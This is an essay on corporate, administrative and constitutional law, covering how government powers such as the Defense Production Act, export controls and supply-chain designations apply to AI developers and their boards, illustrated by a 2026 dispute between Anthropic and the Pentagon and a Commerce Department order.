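Officials can't avoid the rule by pressing other companies to punish a speaker for them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of offering to overlook unrelated violations at Lloyd's, the insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. An official may try to persuade a company's business partners to drop it, but may not threaten them to suppress speech the official dislikes. Judges distinguish persuasion from threats by considering the official's tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the official mentioned consequences, and how the listener understood the message.

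The same reasoning would cover an official who told a cloud provider to drop an AI developer because of the developer's public criticism. But the developer might not recover its losses. When the case against Vullo went back to the appeals court, the judges found her immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

A board may also give in to a demand even when it could win in court. Kahn recalls that in 2025 Anthropic faced possible liability of tens of billions of dollars for using pirated books, and paid copyright holders $1.5 billion to settle. That dispute was with private parties, but a board threatened by a government would make a similar calculation, and having trustees who own no shares wouldn't reduce the possible loss.

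### Why directors may not defy a binding order

Delaware lets people form corporations only for lawful business. Its courts have concluded that directors who adopt a policy of breaking the law are disloyal to the company, even if the policy makes money, as Open Casebook's *In re Fox Corporation Derivative Litigation* explains.

The best-known statement of the rule came from litigation over the coal company Massey Energy. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had already pleaded guilty to criminal safety violations, and its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had publicly called it silly to think regulators knew more about mine safety than he did. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to make the company obey the law. In 2011 the judge, Leo Strine, declined to block Massey's sale to a competitor, but he thought the claims against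 the directors were strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

Vice Chancellor Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", a line that Allen Matkins' *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co* calls famous. He explained that directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but they must try in good faith to comply until it changes.

Massey's shareholders accused its managers of putting profit ahead of safety. A board that defied a government to protect the public would have a better motive, but a good motive does not excuse directors who knowingly break the law. The PBC statute does not change this, because it protects only directors' balancing decisions and leaves the rest of Delaware's corporation law in force.

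Directors who knowingly cause a company to break the law could have to pay damages themselves, because a charter cannot free them from that liability. Delaware lets the company reimburse them only if they acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think their conduct unlawful. The minimum shareholding for suits over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty should not apply, because this would be an ordinary claim of disloyalty. An investor with very few shares could therefore sue over the resulting fines and lost business.

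Other jurisdictions may be more lenient toward directors who let a company break the law. The law professor William Moon calls Nevada and the Cayman Islands "corporate lawbreaking havens" in an essay discussed by Allen Matkins. Moving a company to Nevada might protect its directors from shareholder lawsuits, but the company and its executives would still face government penalties.

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Foundation can choose directors who are willing to challenge government demands in court, but they cannot avoid the rule by replacing directors who comply, because the new directors would have the same duty.

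### Challenging an order instead

A company can lawfully contest an order by suing. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, expected Anthropic to respond to a Defense Production Act order by complying under protest and immediately asking a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can sometimes be granted within days.

Directors don't breach their duties by contesting regulators' citations, although a bad record can make the challenges look worse. In 2009 Massey contested 34% of its safety citations, compared with an industry average of 27%. Massey had every right to appeal, but Strine called it a high-risk strategy for a company with proven violations to treat itself as the victim of its regulators.

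Complying under protest works well for a temporary ban on selling a model, because the company can put the model back on sale if it wins in court. But if the order is to hand over a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, officials could copy them, and a later court victory might not recover every copy. A board facing that kind of order would need a judge to act before the deadline.

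An order that officials had no power to issue is not legally valid, but directors who ignore one risk a court finding that it was valid. Careful legal advice reduces the danger to directors under Delaware law, because the rule concerns knowing violations and directors may rely in good faith on expert advisers. The company could still face penalties if the advice turned out to be wrong.

A company may also lose the chance to challenge a demand if it waits to do so as a defence. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat sellers who had broken wartime price controls. Because the sellers had not used the special procedure Congress had provided for objections, they could not argue at trial that the controls were invalid. A company has even less room to refuse a court order. It generally has to obey an injunction until a court lifts it, and a judge can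 punish disobedience even if the injunction later proves to have been wrong.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Most federal tools stop a company from doing something or deny it business. The Defense Production Act can require it to work for the government. An order for AI services would normally go through these steps:

1. The president, or an agency acting for the president, decides that a contract is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".
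2. The agency places an order with a priority rating.
3. The company accepts or rejects the order in writing, normally within 15 working days, or ten for the highest rating. Rozenshtein explains that it may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. The Commerce Department can direct otherwise.
4. If the company accepts, it fills the order ahead of its other work. It may not charge the government more, or impose different terms, than it does for comparable orders.

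Anyone who wilfully refuses to perform a duty under this part of the Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, under a penalty clause printed with the U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*. The U.S. Code sets the same maximum for refusing the Act's demands for information. The fine is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but an executive would care about the prison term. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, which a judge could then enforce with much larger fines for contempt.

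The Act also makes compliance safer, because Section 4557 protects companies from damages for anything that results from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a company delayed a customer's work to serve the Pentagon, the customer could not recover its losses from the company. Directors unsure whether an order was valid would therefore risk much less by obeying it than by refusing.

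The Act's main powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again. Congress postponed the expiry from 30 September through a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding law signed in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the powers expire, agencies will be unable to issue new priority-rated contracts, but companies must keep carrying out existing ones. The law firm Haynes Boone adds that agencies could arguably still place new orders under some existing rated contracts.

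A lapse in the Defense Production Act would probably be short. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and the most recent gap lasted from October into November 2025. The administration also uses the Act often. President Trump invoked it in October 2026 to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). The protection for companies that comply does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

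A House bill would narrow the president's power to issue priority orders under the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would allow these orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and would extend the Act to 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The new condition might not restrain a president much, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and have done so often.

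### Whether the Act reaches a model's limits or its training

Lawyers disagree about whether a priority order can change what an AI developer sells. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon could have made of Anthropic. It could have demanded Claude without the contract's limits on use, or ordered the company to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer resisted the restricted uses.

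The government could argue against the contract limits by saying that it wanted the same model with the same weights, only on different terms. The Act also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, which is very broad. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service, and that an unrestricted Claude is a product it doesn't sell to anyone.

Two rules help Anthropic. A company may reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and the ban on imposing different terms implies that the government can receive the same terms as everyone else. But Anthropic exempts some military work from its ordinary usage policy, so the government could argue that the policy's limits are negotiable and not part of the product. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government. Charlie Bullock, who has studied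 how the Act applies to AI, told him that neither side's argument was a "slam dunk".

The government's case for forced retraining is weaker because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has written that if Congress had meant to make companies accept orders for things they do not ordinarily supply, it should have made that clear. Some agencies read the Act more broadly, and the government could point to its definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. But courts have become sceptical of officials who claim sweeping powers under ambiguous laws.

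There is little precedent for either demand. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said no government had used the Act to compel a product its maker considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. The Biden administration applied the Act to AI developers, but only to make them report on their training and safety tests.

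Rozenshtein's closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that helps courts carry out their existing powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, so officials using it would start from a stronger position.

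Forcing a developer to retrain a model might also count as compelled speech, if the developer's choices about the model's values resemble an editor's choices about what to publish. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

Officials may not use the Act to make a private person help with chemical or biological weapons unless the president, or a cabinet-level official the president has chosen, personally authorises it. No similar safeguard covers autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, so a board could not cite one to refuse to help with either.

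Officials can benefit from this uncertainty without issuing an order because, as Baker observed, a power they might have can be enough to get a result through consultation. But threatening both an order and a designation would give a company an argument in court. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, who called it "incoherent" to treat the same supplier as a security risk and as an asset worth commandeering.

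### Export controls and secret surveillance orders

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States. It can do this through a public rule or, much faster, through a letter to a single company. In April 2025 the department used such a letter to tell the chip designer Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China, and Nvidia warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges.

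A company risks far more by ignoring a valid export control than by defying an order under the Defense Production Act. Criminal fines reach $1 million, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. The department can also withdraw a company's right to export anything the department controls. But because export controls can only prohibit, they can cut off foreign users' access to a model, as the June directive did, without being able to make a developer build a weapon or serve the military.

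However, the government can use export licences as leverage. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. A developer that depended on foreign customers might similarly accept a Pentagon contract term to get permission to sell to them.

Surveillance orders can be harder for a mission structure to deal with because the company may have to keep them secret. The FBI can demand certain customer records from communications companies with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval. It normally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in private, to read messages in an intelligence investigation. Congress wrote section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which it must periodically renew, to let officials make American providers help monitor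 foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person.

A provider can contest these demands, but largely out of public view. Yahoo challenged an early version of the section 702 programme in 2007, lost, and began to comply in 2008 after the government asked the court to fine it $250,000 a day.

A company that receives a national security letter with a secrecy order may generally tell only its lawyers and the people whose help it needs to comply. That might exclude most of the board. It would almost certainly exclude Anthropic's trustees, who do not run the company, unless the FBI allowed the company to tell them. A trust or foundation can't replace directors over an order it doesn't know about.

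These laws require companies to provide data and technical help. It is an open question whether that help could include changing a model to monitor its users for the government, and a court might decide this in secret.

### What courts can stop

A president cannot take over a company by executive order alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

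Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case has become the usual guide to presidential power. In his view, a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authority, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes and had decided against it, so Truman was in the weakest position.

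Under *Youngstown*, officials who wanted an AI developer's model would need to name a statute that let them take it. Because Congress has passed broad laws on defence production and exports, most disputes would be about what those laws allow. If a court found that the Defense Production Act covered the demand, the president would be acting with Congress's authority and *Youngstown* would give the company little help.

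To challenge a federal agency's decision, companies usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a federal court cancel decisions that exceed the agency's powers, skip a required step or lack a reasoned explanation. The court looks at the reasons the agency gave at the time, so officials can't defend a spiteful decision with a better reason they thought of after the company sued. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have also interpreted ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading.

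Court review is limited where an AI developer might need it most. Congress exempted decisions under the export-control law from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on court review. A company can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds what the law allows, but it can't win just by showing that the order was poorly reasoned. Under section 3252, an agency that limits disclosure of its reasons can also keep some of its actions out of court. Judges are reluctant to read such limits as blocking constitutional claims unless Congress said so explicitly.

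Any company can bring these cases, whatever its charter, but its board has to authorise the lawsuit and keep paying for it while the company loses contracts. Beyond the company's legal rights, the Trust may help most by protecting the directors it elects. Investors who wanted to end the dispute could vote out an ordinary board before a judge ruled, but they could not vote out those directors.

### State shareholdings and golden shares

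A government that owns part of a company can influence it without issuing orders, and its influence depends more on the rights attached to its shares than on their number. The U.S. government holds one preferred share in U.S. Steel, known as a golden share, meaning a small holding with a veto over important decisions. In September 2025, about three months after receiving the share, the administration objected to the company's plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, and the company dropped the plan.

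The government has much more stock in Intel, a chipmaker, but fewer rights. In August 2025 it agreed to take 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, money Intel was already due to receive in federal grants and other payments. It got no board seat. It agreed to vote with the board on most matters, which would tend to protect Intel's directors from other shareholders.

The Intel deal is still not very reassuring. About two weeks before it, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan kept his job, and the government acquired a stake in the company. Officials had put pressure on Intel before the government owned any of it, and the government's promise to vote its shares with the board doesn't stop them from doing so again.

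The government can also buy stakes in companies under the Defense Production Act, which lets it finance industries it considers essential to defence as well as issue priority orders. The Pentagon used this power in July 2025 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. The House bill would set rules for such investments. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for the Act in the 2027 financial year.

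Even a small stake in a leading AI developer would be expensive to buy. OpenAI proposed that several developers give the administration 5%, which would cost $50 billion at market prices for a company worth $1 trillion. Half of the same company, the share Sanders proposed for each big AI company, would cost ten times as much. A government that wanted a stake would therefore probably ask for it in exchange for an export licence, a contract or the end of a dispute, for example. The board can lawfully refuse, though the company may badly need what the government is offering.

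### Whether special voting shares would stop a takeover

Both companies' special shares would work well against a government that only bought stock. Buying every share in Anthropic's offering would have cost about $94 billion, and the government still could not have chosen a single director against the founders' wishes.

A negotiated golden share would need the board's cooperation. Delaware normally requires directors to approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, so four directors at Anthropic could block any new class of stock that required an amendment. Delaware also gives a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that would weaken its powers. Delaware courts read that right narrowly, and the Trust might not get a vote on a new share that only diluted its influence. The government could also ask for a contract that let it veto certain decisions without holding a share.

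Directors have much less choice if the company is running out of money. In September 2008 the insurer AIG needed an emergency loan of up to $85 billion from the Federal Reserve, which required preferred stock with nearly 80% of the votes in return. A judge later found that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand the stock, but awarded shareholders nothing because AIG would otherwise have gone bankrupt. An appeals court then ruled that the shareholders had no right to bring the claim. An AI developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments could find itself in a similar position if its revenue collapsed. Special voting shares would not protect directors who had to choose between that kind of rescue and bankruptcy.

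Seizing a healthy company is harder. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The Selective Service Act still allows the president to take over a plant whose operator refuses a compulsory order for certain military goods. Congress wrote that law in 1948 with factories and mines in mind, and officials would have to read it very broadly to cover an AI model.

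Congress could pass a new seizure law. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation, which for Anthropic would normally be close to the company's market value. But Congress could authorise the government to take only the Class T share, which might be enough. That share has no claim on profits and no market price, so a court might value it at very little.

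Congress could also change the rights attached to shares without transferring the shares themselves. For example, it could require government approval of every director at a large AI developer, and federal law would override the company's charter. Delaware could change shareholders' rights as well, since it reserves the right to amend its corporation law for existing companies. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices relied heavily on China's potential access to Americans' data, so a law aimed at an American-owned developer would need a different justification.

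The Constitution also forbids Congress to punish a named person or company without a trial. That might stop a law written openly as revenge on one developer, but Congress can usually describe such a law as protection. In 2018 Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, argued that Congress had punished it by barring its products from government systems. A federal appeals court disagreed because the ban was meant to keep those systems safe.

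A mission structure would at least provide another plaintiff. The Trust owns the Class T share and the Foundation owns Class N stock, so either could claim that the government had taken its property. Either could sue in its own name even if officials had persuaded the company's directors not to fight.

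## What happened when the US government pressed Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and it sued after the government punished it for refusing. In June the company obeyed an export-control order the day it arrived, then worked with the Commerce Department to get the order lifted. Anthropic's executives handled both disputes, and there is little public evidence of what its directors and trustees did.

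### Two limits on military use

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of the Pentagon dispute, most of which neither side contests. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser rules than the commercial one. Claude Gov could help with offensive cyber operations, for example, but Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

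Only the contract enforced these two limits. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. From December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and were not a judgement on how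 the military operates.

One of two incidents that made the Pentagon more suspicious was a meeting on 4 December. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said there that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operations. But having to call a supplier before an urgent mission comes close to the veto that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking.

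The other incident followed the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the use of its technology in the raid. Michael wrote that Anthropic's questions made him doubt whether the company would leave its software running. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

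### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. By Heck's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

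Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. In a statement reported by Fortune (2026), the company said that it was not walking away from negotiations, but that the Pentagon's latest wording had made almost no progress on either limit.

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

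Agencies began cutting off access the same day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of the company's products. The agency that maintains US nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

The Pentagon wrote its justification after the announcement. Michael signed off a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Yet on the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received official notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic was therefore still negotiating nearly a week after its refusal. Lin did not describe the draft's wording in enough detail to show whether Anthropic had softened either limit.

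Amodei made a settlement harder with a message he wrote to staff within hours of the announcements on 27 February. In it, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. The message leaked on 4 March. Anthropic published an apology from him, in which he said the company had nothing to gain from escalating the dispute. The two sides did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

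### Two courts and two results

The Pentagon had used both supply-chain statutes, which go to different courts, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | District court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The president's order to agencies, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: blocked all three | 8 April: left the designation in force |
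| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, two votes to one |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| What came next | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused section 3252 and had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company.

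Her finding about motive rested largely on timing. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years while praising Claude. It hadn't mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and it punished Anthropic the day after Amodei's statement. During the case, the government also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining argument, based partly on Anthropic's statements to the press, was that it could no longer trust the company.

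Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company. The ruling allowed Anthropic to work with other agencies and with contractors again, but it could not restore the contract.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the court in Washington ruled.

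In April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict.

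In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation over Judge Karen Henderson's dissent. They held that section 4713 covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work for the government, even with good motives. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic had argued that it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon will want newer versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves during training. Lin had pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it, and that nothing in the government's file explained why this was not enough. She had also found nothing showing which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The Washington judges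 accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining how each contractor used Claude.

The courts also disagreed about Anthropic's speech. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the company's campaigning on AI safety was protected, but found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term. Lin's reasoning would give a company some protection if officials retaliated against it for publicly explaining a refusal. The D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning would let the Pentagon exclude a supplier for the refusal itself, so keeping quiet would not help.

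Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation. She thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate sabotage, not to stop a supplier from openly enforcing its terms.

The majority's reading of section 4713 is bad for mission structures, because a company's good intentions are no defence and its declared mission may even be used against it. In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly change a model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". But the majority in Washington relied on Anthropic's refusal and its control over training, and every AI developer has that control.

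Together, the rulings leave Anthropic excluded from Pentagon systems, including contractors' work on them, but free to sell to other agencies and to contractors for unrelated work. Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

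### The export-control order in June

The June order came from the Commerce Department and had a different legal basis. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that it was an "is-informed" letter, the same kind of single-company order that Nvidia received in 2025. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to access to them.

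According to Just Security, Anthropic complied the same day. It withdrew both models for all users, including Americans, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality in time.

Anthropic then got its models back by satisfying the department rather than by winning in court. The department first authorised release to specific trusted partners. On 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of the models reaching people who should not have them.

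The Commerce Department was able to do all this alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global reported. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the administration's "recurring flip-flopping". A company can hardly plan for such orders if officials can issue and withdraw one within three weeks.

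Anthropic's mission structure was the same in February and June, so it cannot explain why the company refused one demand and obeyed the other. The law is a better explanation, because Anthropic could lawfully decline a contract term, but ignoring an export control could have sent its executives to prison. The company could have complied and sued at the same time, but a lawsuit might have taken longer than fixing the problem.

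The two demands also differed in substance. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove safeguards, while the Commerce Department was worried about a way to bypass them. A company founded on safety had less reason to fight the Commerce Department's order, even if it thought the order excessive. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would respond to a binding order to do something its leaders consider dangerous.

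Anthropic's cooperation with the Commerce Department did not end its dispute with the Pentagon. In early September the commerce secretary described the company's differences with the government as resolved, but the Pentagon kept its designation, according to a headline listed beside 杨's *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. If Anthropic had conceded the Pentagon's terms to get its models back, the Pentagon would have had little reason to keep the designation.

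### Who made the decision

Amodei was the public face of the refusal. He negotiated with Michael, met Hegseth and issued the statement of 26 February. Heck was the only other Anthropic employee Lin named in her account of the negotiations. Lin did not mention a board vote or any advice from the Trust, but that is only weak evidence that the directors were not involved, because she did not need either to decide the case.

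The board probably knew what Amodei intended. He is a director, the argument had been running for months, and a chief executive would normally consult the board before putting billions of dollars of revenue at risk. The three days between the ultimatum and the deadline were enough time for an emergency meeting. The directors did not overrule him, though a majority could have, which suggests that they either agreed with his refusal or did not want to fight him over it.

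In June the directors had much less time. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation first, but even if they had, part-time trustees could hardly have contributed much before the models went offline. The letter that ended the controls went to Tom Brown, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which also suggests that executives dealt with the department directly.

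Anthropic also adopted the two limits before the Trust gained the right to elect a board majority, so that majority cannot be why it adopted them, though the trustees may have supported them.

Anthropic's public benefit status barely figured in the lawsuit. The company argued that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That resembles the language of its charter, but the founders of an ordinary company could say the same about their intentions. Lin enforced rights that every company has.

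The structure may still have helped by making Amodei and the directors feel safe from investors, which would leave no record. Testing this would require knowing what they would have done without that security, and even they probably could not say for certain.

### What the investors did

Investors had good reason to worry. Anthropic told the court that if the punishments took full effect, it would lose half to all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the most it could have earned from the Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in fear or confusion. One partner with a contract worth millions a year stopped using Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

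Investors raised similar concerns, according to the sworn statements Lin cited. She did not report that any investor had tried to force a settlement or replace directors.

Some investors, including Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Candide Group and Pluralize Capital, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Most of them are small or mission-minded investors that risked little by joining.

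Amazon and Google, which had far more at stake, did not sign that brief. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which both belong, joined other technology trade groups in a separate brief supporting Anthropic. Large technology companies also sell to the government, so a precedent that let officials blacklist a supplier over contract terms could threaten them. They may have cared more about preventing that precedent than about reaching a quick settlement.

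Even if investors had wanted Anthropic to settle, they probably could not have forced it to by voting, because preferred shareholders, who are mainly outside investors, had elected only one director. The Trust kept up to half of the board seats away from investors, but the founders would have been an obstacle even without it. Many start-up founders control their boards through ordinary voting stock, so a company without a trust could have been just as hard for investors to overrule.

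Investors could instead have refused to put in more money, which no voting structure can prevent. Too few did so to hurt Anthropic. By the summer, government lawyers were citing the rise in its valuation as evidence that the designation had done no real harm. Lin replied that the rise reflected her injunction, which had restored most of Anthropic's business while the case continued.

Her answer is persuasive about the wider boycott, which was in force for only 27 days. It is less persuasive about the Pentagon's own exclusion, because the D.C. Circuit never suspended the section 4713 designation. That designation was still in force in November, when investors bought about $94 billion of shares in the public offering. They evidently thought Anthropic could prosper without the Pentagon, but they might have judged a boycott by every military contractor very differently.

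### Other reasons Anthropic might have refused

The founders' convictions are the simplest explanation. In January, weeks before the ultimatum, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the use of AI for surveillance and repression by democratic governments. He had also defended the limits since December in private, where doing so could not win him public approval. After he published the essay, giving in would have damaged his reputation, so he also had a self-interested reason to refuse. The same convictions left him free to compromise on everything else. In a CBS interview reported by Fortune (2026), he called the company "very lean forward" about working with the military.

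Anthropic's employees may have mattered too, because a developer would lose its main advantage if its researchers left. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told the California court that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in Washington in a personal capacity. If people at rival companies felt this strongly, Anthropic's own staff probably did too. In a leaked message, Amodei told them that Anthropic had held its red lines "with integrity", which reads like an attempt to keep their loyalty. But there is no direct evidence that staff threatened to resign in February, or that he feared they would.

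After the refusal, consumers downloaded Claude in large numbers, but business customers were alarmed, and contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on it. Amodei could not have counted on the downloads when he made his decision. He must have expected the reaction from businesses, since Hegseth had threatened to cut the company off from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Concern for business customers would have been a reason to settle.

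Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon agreement, which brought in little of its revenue. A developer that depended on defence work could not have refused the terms so easily, even with five determined trustees. But Anthropic's size does not explain why it refused, because the threatened losses were far larger than the contract and accepting the terms would have avoided them.

Anthropic may also have expected the courts to protect it. The threats contradicted each other, Hegseth's boycott had no obvious legal basis, and the company obtained an injunction less than three weeks after suing. At the main stage of the Washington case, at least 15 outside groups filed briefs for Anthropic, including 149 former judges and a group of former military service secretaries. The docket lists one brief for the government. Anthropic still lost in September, and in February nobody could have known how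 either court would rule. A board that refuses because it trusts the courts may wait years to find out whether they will protect the company.

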